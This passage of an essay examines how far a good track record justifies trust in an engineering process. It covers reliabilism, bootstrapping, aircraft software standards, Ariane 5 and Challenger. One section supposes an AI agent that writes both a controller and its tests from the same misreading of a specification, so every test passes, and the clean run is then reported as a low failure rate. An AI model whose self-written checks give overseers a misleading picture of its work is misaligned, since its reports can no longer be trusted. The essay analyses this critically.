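Using the same record, an owner who counts the steam-line jobs should expect the new controller to fail, while one who counts the Leeds jobs should expect it to work. Only two jobs fit both descriptions, and both succeeded. An observer who began with no opinion should then put the chance of a third success at 75%. Adding a few more details, such as a German pump and a February start, would probably leave no past cases.

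To choose between the forecasts, the owner has to find out why six steam-line jobs went wrong. Perhaps the other offices used an old model of steam flow that Leeds has replaced. If so, the thirty Leeds jobs are the better guide. Or perhaps steam lines create conditions that the firm's test bench can't imitate. If Leeds uses the same bench, its two successes may have been luck, and four in ten is nearer the truth. A salesman could truthfully quote the Leeds figure in either case, so the owner needs a fact about the work to decide which class of jobs to rely on.

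The same difficulty arises for process reliabilism, a well-known theory of knowledge. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, proposed that whether a belief is justified depends on whether the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Perception and memory usually do, while guesswork and wishful thinking don't. Goldman saw that how reliable a process appears depends on how one describes it. If the description is so narrow that the process occurs only once, its success rate must be either 0% or 100%.

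Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, turned this into an objection to the whole theory. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The events that produced this belief happened only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and Smith's looking belongs to many types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, of classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). These types differ greatly in reliability, so we can't use the theory to evaluate Smith's belief until we decide which type counts.

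Conee and Feldman insist that the choice must follow a principle. They compare reliabilism without such a principle to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then deciding which type was suitable once the winner is known. They look for a principle in common sense, in psychology and in the context of conversation, and judge the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

Philosophers disagree about how much this damages reliabilism in particular. Michael Bishop argues that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the problem, while Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, argues that it is a problem only for reliabilism and a few closely related theories. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, treats part of it as an empirical question about how often people agree when they judge reliability. People with no stake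 in the matter may well agree about Smith and the maple, but a salesman and a nervous customer probably won't agree about the Leeds office.

Engineers have one advantage over philosophers here because they need a class for only one decision, not a theory for all beliefs. Conee and Feldman themselves describe a driver who can start an old car by rolling it downhill, by jump-starting it, or by praying and turning the key. When this driver calls a method reliable, everyone knows which type the driver means. A buyer and a supplier can likewise agree in advance on what counts as a similar job. Neither can then choose the class after seeing the results, though they may still have agreed on the wrong one.

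### Reliable, but unable to show it

Under reliabilism, a belief can be justified even if the person who holds it cannot show that the process behind it is reliable. This is directly relevant to processes like the spring workshop's. Goldman gives the example of someone who once had compelling evidence for a belief but has since forgotten that evidence. This person can no longer defend the belief, but Goldman thinks it is still justified because it was formed on good evidence and memory preserved it.

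Goldman restricted the theory to processes inside the believer's head, so applying it to a workshop takes an extra step. The spring workers believe the next batch will last because they followed the recipe. If batches made that way nearly always last, the workers' way of forming such beliefs is reliable, and by Goldman's standard the beliefs are justified even though nobody in the workshop can explain the second heating.

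Internalists reply with the traditional view, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a belief is justified when it is reasonable from the believer's own point of view. Many take this to mean that the belief fits the believer's evidence. In a standard example, someone has a reliable clairvoyant power but no reason to think so, and suddenly believes that the mayor is in Paris. Intuitively, this belief is not justified. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) counts the case among the three most important problems for the theory.

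Goldman considered a similar case, a world where a kindly demon makes wishes come true, so that wishful thinking is reliable. He offered several responses, including accepting that wishful thinking would justify beliefs there, but he was unsure which was best.

The internalist's standard is more useful to a buyer. "Trust the process if it is reliable" is sound advice, but nobody can follow it without some way of telling whether the process is reliable. Goldman wouldn't necessarily disagree, since he aimed to explain what makes beliefs justified, not to help people find out which of their beliefs are justified. The reliabilist is still right that the workers' inability to explain the springs doesn't make the springs any worse. It only makes it harder for a buyer to tell this workshop from one with an equally old recipe and bad springs.

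### The fuel gauge

If a reliable source can justify beliefs before anyone has checked it, it seems that someone could also use the source to justify believing that it is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts how the philosopher Jonathan Vogel made this point with a story about a driver called Roxanne. Her car has a reliable fuel gauge, and she believes whatever it shows, although she has no evidence that it works. She then sets out to learn whether it is reliable.

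1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full". Her eyesight is reliable, so this belief is justified.
2. Going by the gauge, she believes that the tank is full. The gauge is in fact reliable, so this belief is justified too.
3. She puts the two beliefs together and concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion.
4. She does the same on many other days, at many fuel levels, and finds that the gauge was right every time.
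5. She infers by induction that the gauge is reliable.

Every step uses a reliable process, so by reliabilist standards Roxanne now knows that her gauge is reliable, even though she has never looked in the tank. Vogel called this kind of reasoning bootstrapping and argued that any theory that allows it must be mistaken.

Stewart Cohen, another philosopher, argued that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before that person knows the source is reliable. Cohen says all such theories make it too easy to know that a source is reliable. The natural remedy is to require people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. But to find that out they would need another source, which they would first have to know was reliable, and they would soon run out of sources. Ancient sceptics used a similar argument, known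 as the problem of the criterion, to suggest that people should suspend judgement about everything.

Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) had already examined this kind of circle in the case of perception. One could try to show that perception is reliable by collecting many beliefs that people formed by looking and counting how many were true. But checking one of these beliefs, such as that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, involves looking. A camera only postpones this, since somebody must look at the photograph. The argument is circular because anyone who accepts its premises is already trusting perception in practice. It is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, since the conclusion that perception is reliable isn't one of the premises.

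Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if people can have justified perceptual beliefs without first establishing that perception is reliable. But it can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception. In a later book, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alston conceded that a crystal-ball gazer could defend crystal balls in the same way, and said that this kind of defense offers "a stone instead of bread".

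This defence is much weaker for engineering processes than for perception. People accept this circularity in perception because they have no other way to find out about the physical world, whereas Roxanne could have checked her fuel gauge with a dipstick.

### When a process writes its own tests

Suppose an AI agent writes the valve controller and its tests, runs the tests and reports the score. The specification says that a sensor sends 0 when a valve is closed, but the agent takes 0 to mean open. It writes both the program and the tests from this misreading, so all 500 tests pass. After 200 such projects, the agent has passed 100,000 tests without a failure, and someone uses the rule of three to announce a failure rate below 3 in 100,000.

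The arithmetic is correct, but it measures how often the agent's programs disagree with the agent's own tests. A program with this fault passes all those tests, so a clean run is certain whether or not the program has the fault. After 100,000 tests, the probability p that the program is fault-free is unchanged.

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum calls this sort of exercise a no-lose investigation. The investigator knows beforehand that the result may support a claim but cannot count against it. In his example, a king hears a rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if the rumour is true and convincing inventions if it is false. After an evening of these stories, the king has learned nothing about the rumour, even if every story is true.

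Tests that an agent writes for itself are usually better than that, because they can fail. They may catch a crash, a mistyped variable or two parts of the program that disagree. They are evidence against such slips, but not against a misunderstanding that the agent carries into both the program and the tests. This limitation is serious if, as the National Research Council found, mistakes about what a system should do cause far more trouble than coding errors. StrongDM's practice of hiding its test descriptions from the coding agents partly addresses it, as long as whoever wrote the descriptions did not share the agents' misunderstanding.

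Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning. Some think its only fault is that it fails to convince someone who doubts the gauge, but nobody in the story doubts it, and she still seems to have learned nothing. Weisberg (2010), in *Bootstrapping in General*, compares her induction to generalising from a small or biased sample. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) replies that a complete ban on such reasoning goes too far and that modest restrictions would be enough. Barnett thinks the mistake comes earlier, when Roxanne uses the gauge to form a belief about the tank. On this view, people may not appeal to a questionable source on any matter, including its own reliability.

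Another diagnosis is that Roxanne would have reached the same conclusion if the gauge had been broken. Some philosophers hold more generally that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this condition also rules out some ordinary knowledge from induction, which is a serious drawback. But it works well as a practical question about a test report. An owner can ask what the score would have been if the agent had misread the specification, and here it would have been 100%.

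These disagreements matter less for the owner than for a theory of knowledge, because a dipstick would help on any of these accounts. But the check has to be independent of the gauge's float, since a second gauge wired to the same float would still agree with the first if the float stuck.

### Where the theory of steel comes from

A firm building its first footbridge trusts its design because of beam theory. Engineers trust beam theory because beams have behaved as it predicts. If theories rest on past trials, the two grounds for trust may both be records that differ only in length.

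One could answer that a theory differs from a record because it explains why something works. Suppose a firm has built a hundred footbridges, each ten metres long, and receives an order for one of twenty metres. The firm can't work out what to change from its hundred successes alone. According to beam theory, if a walker stands in the middle of a simple beam, doubling the span doubles the greatest bending moment and makes the beam sag eight times as far. Before cutting any steel, the firm can use the theory to work out how much deeper the beam must be.

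But an untested explanation is no reason to trust anything. Medieval physicians explained bloodletting by the balance of four fluids in the body, and could apply that explanation to almost any disease. Beam theory deserves more confidence because people have loaded beams and measured what happened. Even the second valve firm's exhaustive check, which is a matter of logic, runs on a computer and a checking program that people trust partly because both have worked before.

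The alternative is that the difference is one of breadth and independence. The trials behind beam theory far outnumber any one firm's bridges. They cover wood, iron and steel, and most of the people who ran them had no stake in whether this firm gets the contract. Norton gives a good example of what independence adds. Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin showed that about a dozen different ways of measuring Avogadro's number, which gives the size of atoms, produced roughly the same value. If there were no atoms, this agreement would have been an astonishing coincidence. A dozen repetitions of one method would have been weaker evidence, because a flaw in the method could have affected them all.

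This answer does better in an extreme case. If the first valve firm had delivered 100,000 controllers to every existing kind of plant, and outside inspectors had examined each one for faults, the owner would have little reason to prefer the second firm for another ordinary job. But if the owner's plant were of a kind that nobody had built before, the owner would still have to ask what it had in common with the older ones. Adding more old plants to the list wouldn't answer that. A theory can, because it connects trials of one kind to cases of another. For example, it allows a test on a short beam in a laboratory to count in favour of a bridge that nobody has built.

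The two grounds therefore differ mostly in breadth and independence, though a theory is needed to apply the wider evidence to the process. An independent ground can rest on experience, but it must be independent of the record of the process in question. If the spring workers made up an explanation of the second heating with no evidence except their own springs, it would not be an independent ground, and a customer who counted both the springs and the explanation would be counting the same evidence twice.

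Norton's answer to Hume relies on the same picture. Facts license predictions, earlier inductions established those facts, and other facts licensed those inductions. Norton regards this as the ordinary practice of science, and as much less troubling than an endless series of rules that justify other rules. He leaves open where the chains end, perhaps in plain facts of experience, and admits that some of them might be circular. *Direct Inference in the Material Theory of Induction* (2022) notes that this part of the theory has attracted considerable criticism. A bridge engineer doesn't have to settle that dispute to use beam theory as an independent reason, because whatever the theory ultimately rests on, it isn't this firm's bridges. Roxanne, by contrast, had no evidence for her gauge except the gauge itself.

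### Alchemy

In December 2017, two prominent researchers disagreed publicly about how far machine learning could rely on methods that worked but that nobody could explain. Ali Rahimi of Google was accepting the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper written with Ben Recht. In his speech he said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he meant the growing use of tricks that work well in practice but are very poorly understood. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who worked at Facebook, replied that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but argued that inventing new methods is also an important goal and that engineering artifacts have almost always come before the theory that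 explains them.

LeCun compared researchers who keep to methods they understand to someone who looks for lost car keys under the streetlight because the light is there. Plenty of history supports him. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before there was a science of thermodynamics, which people developed partly because of the engines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. A rule against using anything without a theory would have delayed the theories as well as the benefits.

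Rahimi did not deny that the tricks worked. Alchemists made real discoveries too, but they also believed that they could turn base metals into gold and that leeches cured diseases. In Norton's terms, they lacked the facts to interpret their own record. Before modern chemistry, someone who failed to make gold from lead could not tell whether the method was wrong or the task was impossible. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi also thought that alchemy might be good enough for a photo-sharing service, but that AI had become too important to society for people to develop it so carelessly.

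In 2018 Rahimi and several colleagues proposed some modest remedies. They suggested that researchers remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on its results. This doesn't require a theory of neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to follow. If a program does just as well without one of its tricks, the trick was not the reason for its success. Its makers then know a little more about which features a new program would have to share with the old one for the old one's record to apply.

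The two positions conflict less than their tone suggests. LeCun was mainly defending the freedom to invent, and a researcher who tries an unexplained trick usually risks only some wasted time. Rahimi was more concerned with what happens once other people depend on the result. LeCun's history does not resolve that concern, partly because it draws on things that worked and were explained later, such as steam engines and aspirin. Bloodletting was also used for centuries before anyone understood the diseases it was meant to treat, and doctors have since abandoned it for almost all of them.

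## Why do the two grounds usually agree in conventional engineering?

In established fields, the work that adds successes to a firm's record usually also teaches its engineers why the products succeed, so most engineers never have to take a side between Rahimi and LeCun. They change designs in small steps, investigate failures, build from parts that they understand separately, and learn about a product while making it. The makers of aircraft software have done all of this for decades, and even they have trouble saying which of these habits explains their success.

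### Small steps

Suppose the firm with a hundred ten-metre footbridges takes an order for an eleven-metre bridge instead of a twenty-metre one. The greatest bending moment rises by only a tenth and the sag by about a third. The old bridges are similar enough to count as evidence about the new one, and the engineers have only one change to analyse. If the bridge bounces more than they expected, they also know to look at the effects of the longer span. If they had changed the span, the steel and the joints together, the old bridges would be a poorer guide and any fault would be harder to trace.

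Rushby credits slow change with part of aviation's good record. Generations of aircraft are 10 or 20 years apart, which gives the committees that write the guidelines time to keep up. Medical devices vary much more, so a single set of rules may suit them less well. In a 2013 talk, *Explaining Software Certification*, Rushby suggested that certification had perhaps not worked so well for them.

### Investigated failures

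When engineers find and remove the cause of a failure, the record improves because that failure is less likely to happen again. They also gain a reason that they can apply to designs with no record. For example, programs sometimes contain code that no input seems able to reach. Experience in aviation showed that such code may still run in circumstances that the requirements did not foresee, so developers of critical aircraft software now look for it. A new firm can do the same on its first product and know why.

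Aircraft companies do not publish their internal data, so outsiders learn about software flaws mostly from incident reports. A very safe industry has few incidents, so as its record improves, these reports provide fewer independent reasons for judging its development process.

A rule can also stay in use after the reason for it is gone. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway give the example of a ban on most backward jumps in a program. The ban might have prevented errors when programmers wrote in assembly language, which is close to the machine's instructions, but it does not apply to most modern languages.

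### Separate parts

A part used in many products builds up a track record faster than any one of those products, and engineers can understand it without understanding the whole. On older airliners, the autopilot and the flight management system ran on separate computers and exchanged messages. A faulty autopilot might send bad data to the flight management system, but it could not stop that system from calculating. Engineers could study each system largely by itself and treat its good service as evidence about that system.

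An aircraft made of good parts can still be unsafe. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete aircraft or engines because many dangerous situations arise from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. In one incident that Rushby cites, false signals about the thrust reversers caused the slats on the front of the wings to retract during take-off.

Newer aircraft run many functions on shared computers, and engineers rely on the operating system and the network to stop a fault in one function from reaching the others. The file that configures such a platform may be hundreds of thousands of lines long. Sharing a computer weakens both grounds. A function's record on its own computer is a poorer guide to how it will behave on a shared one, and its engineers can no longer explain its behaviour without also explaining the platform's.

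### What the developers know

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers' main product is their understanding, or "theory," of how the program handles some part of the world, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, people who have a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

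According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why they wrote it that way. They can also see how best to fit in a change, which means recognising that a new demand resembles something the program already does. He held that this kind of resemblance, like the likeness between two faces, cannot be reduced to a list of criteria.

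In one of the two cases Naur used as evidence, a group had written a compiler and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full program text, extensive design notes and the first group's advice. Even so, in several major instances it proposed patches that ignored facilities described at length in the notes and would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. The first group spotted these problems instantly. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

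The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who had worked on it since its design diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they already knew and the annotated code. Programmers at the sites where it ran had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

If Naur is right, a stable team gets both grounds from the same work. Its program builds a track record through use, and the people who repair and extend it learn why it works. When the team breaks up, that understanding is lost. Naur called such a program dead, even if it still runs and produces useful results. A dead program can therefore keep adding to its track record for years, and the loss becomes visible only when someone needs to change the program.

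Naur's two cases, at least one of which he knew only through colleagues, show that good documentation was not enough for those teams. They are too little evidence for his broader claim that rebuilding a program's theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". Barn and Clark objected that people must be able to state such theories independently of the program, because otherwise they can test a theory only by running the finished program, which is too late. A customer or regulator has a similar need. A programmer's private understanding may be an excellent reason for that programmer to trust the program, but other people can use it only if the programmer can explain enough of it for them to check.

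### The rules for aircraft software

DO-178B, the aircraft software guidelines introduced earlier, appeared in 1992. DO-178C replaced it in 2011 with few changes to the core text. Both sort software into levels by the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. They set objectives and mostly leave the methods to the developers. Besides the plans, reviews and tests, developers must trace each requirement to the code and control versions. At higher levels, people outside the development team must do more of the work.

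Separate rules for the whole aircraft limit how often each kind of failure may occur, and the strictest limit is the one-in-a-billion target. One derivation of that figure assumes that a fleet flies ten million hours in its lifetime and that each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures. If none of them is to happen, each must be rarer than about once in a billion hours.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
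|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 28 | 26 |

Level E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety, has no objectives.

In the table, the tolerable failure rate falls by a factor of 100 between Level B and Level A, but DO-178B adds only one objective and some extra independence. The objectives concern correctness, meaning whether the software does what its requirements specify, and none of them measures a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote a warning in DO-178C that developing software to a given level does not imply any failure rate. Rushby, in his 2006 talk *Scientific Certification*, described the reasoning behind the levels as being that developers cannot demonstrate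 how well they have done, so they show "how hard we've tried".

Rushby's answer to the puzzle is that work on correctness makes software more likely to be free of faults, which supports predictions over the whole life of a fleet. But the size of this effect is hard to estimate. By 2013, the Airbus A320 family had flown about 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure. If the DO-178B guidelines alone explained records like this, no more than about one Level A system in ten million could ever suffer a critical failure, and Rushby thought so low a rate was unlikely. In 2011 he suggested the figure might be one in 10,000, and in 2013 he thought one in 100 was not unreasonable. On either figure, much of the record is due to developers' large-scale testing of complete aircraft, which they do not count towards DO-178B.

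### Why the approach seems to work

Rushby gives the guidelines some of the credit. They contain decades of experience, companies apply them diligently, and someone checks that they do. In the United States, engineers approved by the FAA but employed by the companies do much of this checking. This creates an obvious conflict of interest, but these engineers know the systems well and follow the work from beginning to end.

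One likely cause outside the guidelines is the safety culture of the few companies that make aircraft systems, which tend to follow the purpose of a rule as well as its wording. Boeing and Airbus have also worked closely with their suppliers, which makes it less likely that a problem between two systems goes unnoticed.

In the 2006 talk, Rushby described safety culture as implicit knowledge, which makes it sound much like Naur's theory, but the two men drew nearly opposite conclusions. Naur thought such knowledge could never be fully written down, so employers should give programmers permanent positions and treat them as professionals. Rushby thought business practices were eroding the culture, so certification should work on the strength of its written requirements. By 2011 he was worried about large-scale outsourcing to firms with no tradition of safety, whose approved engineers were outside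 consultants. Such a firm could meet every objective and still lack whatever had made the older firms' software safe.

Pilots may also deserve some of the credit. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) suspected that aviation had relied on automation less than people supposed. When a unit that supplies flight data failed on a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005, the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally.

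Earlier that year, two engines had flamed out on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London. Both of the computers that managed its fuel had faults. One could not send its commands, but the system rated it the healthier of the two and put it in control. The backups stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. The crew found some tanks critically low, declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

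A count of crashes alone would record both flights as successes. The crash record partly reflects what crews did after the software had failed. From incidents like these, Rushby estimated that recent aircraft software might fail about once in ten million hours, or more often. That is a hundred times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures, although many of the failures he considered were less serious.

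### Dropping the part that matters

By 2014 more than 22,000 certified jet airliners were in service, and Daniels called the continued absence of passenger crashes blamed on software "a comforting and surprising result". He was worried because people who wanted to cut costs were arguing that some of DO-178B's objectives were unnecessary. He warned that if nobody knows why the standard works, the industry could stop doing something that matters and cause an accident.

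One of the testing rules for Level A shows how this could happen. When a decision in a program depends on several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Developers have to derive the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. They can do this only if the requirements are very detailed, and the measurement also exposes code that no requirement accounts for. A company that saw the rule only as a way to test thoroughly could replace it with another and lose both benefits without noticing.

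In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby described how automation can defeat the purpose of the rule even when developers follow it. An autopilot has two units. The active unit follows complicated rules for entering "roll mode", while the standby unit copies its partner. A program that generates tests tends to find the shortest way to reach each goal, so it tests entry into roll mode by putting a unit on standby and then commanding it to enter the mode. The test counts towards the required coverage, but the complicated rules remain untested. Nobody had written a rule against this, presumably because human testers knew what the test was for.

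Daniels also cited a finding that seems to favour the cost-cutters. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) reported that analysts who examined military aircraft code without running it found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Levels A and B. The programming language seemed to matter far more. C code averaged one anomaly in every 6 to 38 lines, compared with one in 250 for SPARK, a restricted language designed for critical software.

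This is weak evidence against the guidelines. Only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications, and German gave no sample sizes for the comparison. Levels A and B also share 65 objectives, so comparing them cannot show what those objectives achieve. The comparison bears mainly on the extra testing rule and the added independence. German did find "surprising amounts" of dead code, which serves no purpose in the finished program, at both levels. This suggests that the testing rule, which was meant to expose such code, did not always do so.

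### Evidence since Daniels's warning

Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D, while another verified it to Level C and then did the extra work for Levels B and A. Researchers would compare the defects found with the effort spent. He thought a study of real service histories would be better, but doubted that companies had the data or would release it.

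Graydon and Holloway organised the 2014 workshop at which Daniels presented this idea, and found no agreement on what it means for a standard to "work". A standard might reduce uncertainty about safety, prevent particular mistakes, keep incompetent firms out, or give certifiers a reason to refuse a bad design. Several participants thought the best teams would still build safe software without any standard. If so, compliance and safety may occur together because careful firms achieve both. Naur complained in 1985 that nobody seemed to have done a sound study of whether programming methods work, and Graydon and Holloway were still discussing how to begin one.

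In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C. In many places they found no stated reason why meeting a group of objectives should be enough, so their reconstruction just asserts that it is. They also found that the argument relies on a separate process to get the system's requirements right. Their work makes the gaps in the reasoning easier to see, but it did not test whether following DO-178C makes software safer.

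By 2022, Daniels and Tudor could cite a record of some 27,000 airliners and nearly 30 years of service, with no aircraft lost in passenger service because software developed under the guidelines had failed to implement its requirements. They concluded that meeting the objectives had been sufficient. Their claim does not cover software that correctly implements a dangerous requirement, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX.

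Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agreed that the record was extraordinarily impressive, but replied that arguing from it was a loose form of statistical argument. To credit the guidelines, someone would first have to show that most individual systems had achieved the target rate, which is hard because most have not flown enough hours, and then link that success to the guidelines. Only then could they estimate the chance that the same methods will succeed on the next aircraft type.

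The dispute was still going on in 2025. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a discussion on a safety specialists' mailing list, one participant wanted companies to publish their processes together with the reliability they had achieved. Another pointed to a firm whose industrial sensors had run for well over a decade without a software error. Like the aircraft record, this good record does not show which parts of the process produced it. The public evidence on that question is not much better than when Daniels gave his warning.

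### When a condition changes

In aviation, the two grounds have agreed under favourable conditions, including slow change, experienced firms and crews who could recover from failures. Some of this agreement may be luck, in that nobody chose these conditions for their effect on software. A company that doesn't know which conditions mattered can remove one by accident.

Suppose an aircraft maker hands the upkeep of a flight control program to a new contractor. The program and its service record are the same, and the contractor will meet the same 71 objectives. If the old team's understanding kept faults out of each new version, the record is a poorer guide to future versions after the transfer. The maker could wait for a change to go wrong, or it could put Naur's questions to the contractor's programmers beforehand. They should be able to explain why a part of the program is the way it is,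 and how they would fit in a change that nobody has asked for yet. If only the old team can judge the answers, the maker should ask before that team disperses.

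## When has a good record misled engineers, and what do engineering rules ask for beyond it?

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. Software that had worked well on Ariane 4 caused the failure. Official inquiries into this and similar failures show what the engineers could conclude from their past success, what further reason for confidence they lacked, and whether they could have had it in time.

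### Old software on a new rocket

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One part of it aligned the instruments before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the ground team could restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in its last seconds. The team used this feature once, in 1989, and Ariane 5 did not need it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), concluded that the project kept the feature for commonality, presumably because people thought it unwise to change software that worked.

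This part converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never came near that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the conversion failed. The unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

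The Ariane 4 record was genuine, but it could not have revealed this fault. The chance q that the fault would cause a failure on an Ariane 4 trajectory was effectively zero, so a thousand flights would have succeeded with or without it.

Engineers had not analyzed the software under Ariane 5's own flight conditions. They had found seven variables that might cause a conversion error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed physical limits or a wide margin kept the values safe. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's requirements.

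The board found that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. The project had once planned to include the real units in its simulations of complete flights, but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because it regarded the units as already qualified. It also had reasonable technical objections, such as the limited precision of the test signals. The board accepted these objections but thought the value of testing the whole system, even less precisely, outweighed them. After the accident, investigators ran the software with data from the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

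### Damage that became acceptable

Space shuttle engineers, unlike those who worked on Ariane 4, had several warnings before the Challenger accident. On 28 January 1986, a joint in one of Challenger's solid rocket boosters leaked hot gas and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's boosters. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings, but after the second shuttle flight inspectors found that gas had partly eroded one, and more damage followed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and Thiokol, the boosters' maker, responded by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

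All 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident had returned safely. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only loss rates above about 12%. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the engineers' rate, 24 safe flights had a 79% chance, so the record barely favoured either estimate. The condition of the returning hardware was better evidence. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* argued that a rate as low as the managers' would have produced a string of perfect flights, while a higher rate would produce near failures. NASA had already seen some near failures.

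Managers took the near failures as evidence of a safety margin. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when someone cut it to a depth of a full radius. Officials called the difference a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor because its designers allowed for no cracks. Likewise, nobody had designed the rings to erode, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others.

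The calculations behind the margin had also failed by then. In 1984 Thiokol had calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring could seal with 0.095 inches missing. After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found that a ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, though a backup ring had held. The NASA manager responsible for the boosters then declared the problem a constraint on launches, but waived it for each flight that followed.

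The missing reason was an understanding of how cold affected the seals. On the night before the launch, managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights that had suffered damage and saw no pattern. The full history for the joints between the boosters' main segments was as follows:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with seal damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
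| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. Choosing the temperature cutoff after seeing the data can exaggerate such a pattern, but Thiokol's laboratory tests in 1985 also gave evidence that temperature mattered. The testers squeezed an O-ring, then moved the metal away from it, as happens when a joint opens at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The joint that failed on Challenger was at about 31°F.

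Some of the people involved already had this reason, and Thiokol at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F. Its management then reversed the advice over its engineers' objections. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the first recommendation or the recent trouble with the seals.

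Feynman found another record that was clean only because the definition of failure had changed. The FAA's practice is to count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Blades in the shuttle's main engines had cracked, but NASA's reviewers came to count only a complete break as a failure, so by their definition no engine had yet failed.

Feynman thought much better of the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested it as a hostile customer would. The group had found errors only about six times, and each time people studied the origin of the mistake to avoid repeating it. Managers had recently suggested cutting these tests because the tests seemed unnecessary so late in the programme. Feynman opposed the cut because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

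### A new function on an old aircraft

Small steps help engineers learn from past products, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong after many of them. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the 737 was first approved in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wings, changed how the aircraft flew. Boeing added a software function called MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

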